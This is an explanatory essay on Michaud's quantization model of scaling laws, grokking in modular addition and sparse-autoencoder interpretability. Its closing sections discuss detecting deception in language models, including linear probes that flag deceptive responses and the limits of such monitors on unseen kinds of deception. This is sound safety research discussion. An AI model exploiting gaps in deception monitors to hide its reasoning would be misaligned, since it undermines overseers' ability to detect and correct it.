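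In his January 2026 reassessment, Michaud moved to a weak version of the hypothesis and conceded that no clean experiment could now falsify the original. The 2023 paper had already listed the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete as probably its riskiest. The original became hard to test because its defenders can attribute gradual curves to polygenic tokens, wrong exponents to the optimizer, and inconsistent jumps to the random seed. Each explanation is plausible, but together they leave few results that would count against the theory.

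### Forecasting from frequency

Trazzi raised a similar complaint in the interview, playing an angry YouTube commenter. He said that the theory gives things a nice name, that anything could be a quantum if you think hard enough, and that he didn't see what new predictions it makes. Michaud replied mainly by pointing to the toy task, which shows that scaling laws can arise this way. This defence is modest and doesn't really address the complaint about new predictions.

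However, the theory does predict that models learn common skills before niche facts. Michaud goes no further in the interview, but the 2023 paper adds that one could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help with prediction in the training text. A benchmark score should jump if the quanta it depends on have similar frequencies, and improve gradually if their frequencies vary widely.

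Suppose a skill helps with one token in a billion, and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it. The training text must then contain about a trillion tokens. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion, which would contain only about 300 examples, so they should lack the skill at every size. The network must also be large enough to fit this skill after all the more common quanta, of which there are about 20 million if α is 0.083.

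But both inputs, the frequency and the threshold, are guesses. If each could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the forecast ranges from 10 billion to 100 trillion tokens, which is too wide to be of much use.

Facts are the easiest case to test, because researchers can count how often a text mentions a subject together with the answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall across languages, and that the link appears early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a more detailed test, using models trained on Wikipedia text with each mention of a person, place or thing labeled. These models also recalled more frequent facts more easily. Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but made little difference to rarer ones. This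 fits the quantization model quite well, since extra capacity doesn't help a model learn a fact that has too few examples in the data.

A fixed threshold fits less well. Between checkpoints, the largest *LMEnt* model learned about 8 per cent of the facts it had encountered ten times or fewer, and forgot about 5 per cent of those it had encountered more than a thousand times. Because a model may answer correctly at one point and wrongly later, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) does not look for a single moment of learning, but treats recall as a function of the number of encounters. A forecast of this kind could still be useful, but it would give a probability of recall for each fact rather than a date when the model will learn it.

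Skills are harder to count than facts, because no simple search can find, for example, every passage in which knowing how to add would help. Many developers also keep their training data secret. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this by using a model's internal representations to estimate how often terms occur in its training data, with a formula fitted on another model whose data are public. But this method estimates the frequency of terms, not skills, and it requires an already trained model.

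The order in which a network learns quanta also depends on their difficulty. In the theory of Minniti and colleagues, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, computing the eighth power of a number is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. On 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, the network generally learned the more frequent ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When some tasks built on others, the network learned the simpler ones first if both kinds were about equally common. If the dependent tasks were five times as common, it mostly learned those first, apparently by a more direct route. The theory has not yet been tested on natural language.

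Real language models do seem to learn abilities in a fairly stable order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ranked the tasks by when each model first reached a fixed accuracy. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, even though the families had trained on different data. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The order was not consistent when they instead ranked the tasks by when each model reached a percentage of its own best score.

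Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training, without using any earlier scores on that task. They compared the model's internal representation of the task with its representations of other tasks, and the predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, they built each representation from prompts that the model had answered correctly. The method therefore reconstructs how a model came to have an ability, and could not have predicted an ability that no model had yet.

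Text frequency is probably an even worse guide to what models learn after pretraining. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They choose the tasks and how often each comes up, so a skill that is very rare on the internet can be common in this stage of training.

Even a perfectly regular scaling law would not guarantee that a model has any particular ability. Michaud has shown that a model could miss every *M*th quantum without changing the exponent. In the simplest version of the theory, the missing quanta have a combined use frequency of *M*^(−(α+1)), which is about 4 per cent if α is 0.4 and the model misses every tenth quantum. This raises the lowest loss the model can reach, but the rest of the loss falls with the same exponent. A developer who estimates that lowest loss from the curve, as in Chinchilla's formula,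 would see nothing unusual and could not tell from the fit which abilities were missing.

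## Grokking and what the model means for interpretability

The last part of the interview is about grokking, in which a neural network fits its training data perfectly, fails on new data, and then generalizes after much more training. Researchers at OpenAI discovered it in small transformers learning arithmetic. Michaud told Trazzi he was "just a middle author" on his group's two papers about it, which Ziming Liu led. Grokking bears on the quantization model because researchers studying it have come closest to what Michaud hoped to do with quanta, which is to identify the mechanisms in a network and watch them form.

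### Memorizing first, generalizing later

The standard example of grokking is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers on this clock and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The training loss had been close to zero for most of that time, so it is puzzling that the network kept changing.

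*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), the first of the two papers Michaud co-authored, linked generalization to how a network represents numbers. The network turns each number into a vector, called its embedding, and adjusts these vectors during training. In the paper's toy model of ordinary addition, the network adds two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, those for 6 and 8 have the same sum as those for 5 and 9, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right. Learning one pair doesn't help with the other if the embeddings are scattered at random.

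When two training pairs have the same answer, training tends to pull the sums of their embeddings together. With enough such pairs, the embeddings have to be evenly spaced along a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that this takes about 40 per cent of the possible pairs, and real networks had a threshold at about the same point. In modular addition the line has to close into a circle, since the highest number is next to zero. The embeddings of a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 formed a circle at about the time it generalized.

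The same experiments suggested that grokking results partly from poor training settings. It occurred at settings between those where networks generalized promptly and those where they only memorized. With enough dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark then deliberately produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained on 1,000 images instead of the usual 60,000, made the initial weights much larger than normal, and used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The network quickly fitted the 1,000 images, but its accuracy on new images improved much later.

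Their explanation concerns the overall size of the weights, *w*. Networks that generalize tend to have a size near some value *w*_c, while larger weights allow many solutions that fit the training data and generalize badly. A network that starts out too large soon reaches one of these, and then has almost no training error left to correct. If weight decay at rate γ is all that still moves it, its size shrinks as *w*₀e^(−γ*t*), and it reaches *w*_c after a time

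*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. This held for modular addition over roughly a hundredfold range of weight decay, and for MNIST over about a tenfold range. The researchers also nearly eliminated grokking in modular addition by holding the weights at a constant, fairly small size.

Michaud summed up for Trazzi, "We can grok on anything maybe, or maybe not." The caution is reasonable, because grokking was weaker on film reviews than on arithmetic, and networks trained on MNIST with ordinary settings generalized without a delay. *Omnigrok* attributes the difference to representations. Raw images of digits are already a fairly good starting point for recognizing them, whereas a network that adds numbers has to find the right way to represent them before it can generalize.

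### How the network adds

Michaud said his group had found the circle without understanding how the network used it, and that Neel Nanda then explained it. In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues worked out, the network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency *k*, let *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The embedding of *a* contains cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), and later layers combine these with the corresponding values for *b*:

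cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*),

and similarly for the sine. The network then gives every candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct answer. The wrap-around takes no extra work, because a full turn leaves the cosine unchanged.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the next-best answer, whose cosine is 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores lower at another. The network studied most closely used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

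Knowing the mechanism let the researchers track it during training. They repeatedly removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network relied on memorization and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage, although the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly after that, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. The general mechanism had therefore formed gradually, well before the network's performance improved. This is a concrete version of the progress measure Michaud described to Trazzi, though it could not predict when the jump would come.

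Other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different circuit for the same task. Researchers therefore cannot infer how a network performs a task just from knowing that it can.

### Why the general mechanism wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explained the switch as a competition between two circuits that both fit the training data. A network can always reduce its training loss by becoming more confident in the right answers, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit, which produces more confidence for the same total weight, and weakens the other. The delay arises because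 the general circuit takes longer to learn.

Memorization becomes less efficient with each new example, while a general rule stays equally efficient however many examples it covers. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if they continued its training on a small enough subset of the same data. They confirmed this and called it ungrokking. Near the critical size, they also found networks that improved late but only partly, in one case to 83 per cent test accuracy. Nobody had reported either behaviour before, so these results are better evidence for the theory than its fit to the original curves.

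Recent work broadly supports the role of weight decay but disagrees about what causes the delay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay prunes the frequencies the final solution doesn't need. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) traces the delay to a mismatch between the parameter settings that work on the training data and those that work on new data. It also identifies cases within OpenAI's original setup that never grok, which show that several common indicators of grokking aren't enough to predict it.

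Grokking also depends on model size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares the time a network takes to memorize with the time it takes to generalize. The range of sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the modulus increased. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size in the experiment showed delayed generalization with all ten random seeds. Grokking is too sensitive to the setup to be a good model of training in general, even if its mechanisms are unusually clear.

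### Does it happen in language models?

*Omnigrok* reported no clear signs of grokking in large language models, and later work has found at most a local version. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no point at which a model had memorized most of its training data and then suddenly generalized to most test questions. Models memorized different data at different times. But when the researchers matched groups of training data with related test questions, performance on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching training data had levelled off. They showed this for four groups in mathematics.

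*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. It also notes that when researchers fine-tune models before testing them, the fine-tuning could cause some of the pattern. Many local transitions at different times would fit the quantization model, but that model has no separate memorization stage, so it does not predict the delay.

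### From two mechanisms to many

Michaud told Trazzi that in his work on both grokking and scaling, he tries to identify the mechanisms responsible for a network's behaviour. Grokking involves a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one, while a language model might have a very long list of mechanisms. He thought this approach might have started with Nanda's blog post on grokking.

That post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum (2022), comes close to the quantization hypothesis. Under the heading "Phase Changes are Everywhere", Nanda and Lieberum suggest that individual circuits form suddenly, that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many such changes, and that scaling laws may come from the statistics of the circuits. They label all this as speculation, but they include a toy example in which a network learned several simple rules, each with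 its own sudden drop in loss. Michaud and his co-authors added a specific distribution of frequencies, from which they could derive an exponent.

Grokking is only partly analogous to learning quanta. In grokking, two mechanisms compete to do one task and one largely replaces the other, whereas quanta do different tasks and a larger network mostly adds new ones to those it already has. The reason for learning also differs. A new quantum lowers the loss on predictions the network was getting wrong, while a grokking network already gets its training examples right and changes mainly because another solution needs smaller weights. Explaining grokking therefore doesn't confirm the quantization model, but it shows that researchers can sometimes find a mechanism and follow its development.

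### Can researchers list the quanta?

If the quantization model were true, Michaud said, researchers could hope to understand a whole network by listing its quanta and working out how the network implements each one. They could then say which mechanisms produced a particular answer. This might help with mechanistic anomaly detection, or flagging an output because the model arrived at it in an unusual way. A large enough model might also have a mechanism for reasoning about deception, and researchers could check when the model was using it.

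This only works if there is a reasonably definite list of mechanisms. Even in modular addition, the list is unclear, because the five frequencies perform the same calculation side by side and could count as one mechanism or five. The most popular tool for making such a list in language models has a similar problem.

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers developed to deal with superposition, the crowding of features that may explain why single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The features' directions overlap slightly, which causes little confusion as long as only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It approximates the network's internal activity **x** as a weighted sum of directions **d**ᵢ from a large dictionary, by minimizing

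‖**x** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ,

where the weights *f*ᵢ cannot be negative. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to interpret. But the features depended on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one had three, for different kinds of base64 text. This "feature splitting" suggests that the number of items on the list is partly the researcher's choice, though it doesn't make the features wrong. Features also differ from quanta, since a feature is something the network represents and a quantum is something it can do.

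Predicting where lines break in text of fixed width, a skill that Michaud's clustering had found in a tiny model, provides a good test. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave it prose wrapped at various widths and examined its internal activity at each character count. The model represented the count as a position along a curve, and six dimensions captured about 95 per cent of the variation. The curve is a compromise between a separate direction for every count, which would take up too many dimensions, and a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

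To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The model then compares the space remaining with the length of the next word. A sparse autoencoder breaks the curve into a series of features, each active over a range of counts, so it lists many features for a single quantity. These findings give some support to the idea that the clusters correspond to real skills, but less to the idea that each skill is a simple, indivisible part.

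Michaud's later work complicates this picture. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether one could build a small model with only a few chosen skills. They extended multitask sparse parity with tasks that combine several simpler ones. For example, combining four tasks that use three bits each requires computing the parity of twelve bits, which is very hard to learn directly but easy for a network that has already learned the four simpler tasks. They found that learning a narrow task sometimes required training on the whole range of tasks.

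They also tried to extract skills from general models by pruning, or deleting the components a skill doesn't need. Skills often shared components, so removing unwanted skills could damage the ones they wanted to keep. Pruning still worked better than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and additional training could concentrate a skill in fewer components. So a network may have distinct skills without having distinct parts for them, which would make each skill much harder to find.

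Detecting deception may not require a complete list. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. A probe finds a pattern that accompanies deception. This is less than Michaud hoped for, because it doesn't explain how the model reasons and could fail on kinds of deception not included in the tests.

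### Interpretability at larger scales

In his January 2026 reassessment, Michaud concluded from his theory that if scaling only adds ever rarer mechanisms, interpretability tools have to grow along with the models and may miss the new mechanisms.

By the theory's formula, with α = 0.4, if a network goes from 1,000 quanta to 10,000, the 9,000 new ones together help with only about 3 per cent of predictions. The last of them helps with fewer than one in a million, so a researcher who examined a million random predictions would probably see it once or not at all. An interpretability tool could therefore account for nearly everything the larger model does on ordinary text and still miss most of what makes it different from the smaller one.

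Sparse autoencoders already show something like this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied one with 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The rarer a concept was in the text, the larger the autoencoder had to be to include a feature for it. Curved representations could make rare features even harder to find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed in a theoretical model that an autoencoder can use so many of its features to represent a few common curves in finer detail that it finds far fewer rare features, though they were unsure whether this happens in practice.

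The conclusion holds only if scaling just adds mechanisms, and grokking is a small counterexample. In the grokking example, a network replaced thousands of memorized answers with one short algorithm and became easier to understand as it improved. If larger language models also replace narrow tricks with more general methods, the list of mechanisms might grow more slowly than the models' abilities, or even shrink in places. Researchers could also search directly for the few mechanisms that matter most for safety, using text chosen to bring them out, instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. That would make rarity less of an obstacle, but only for dangers that someone has already thought to look for.
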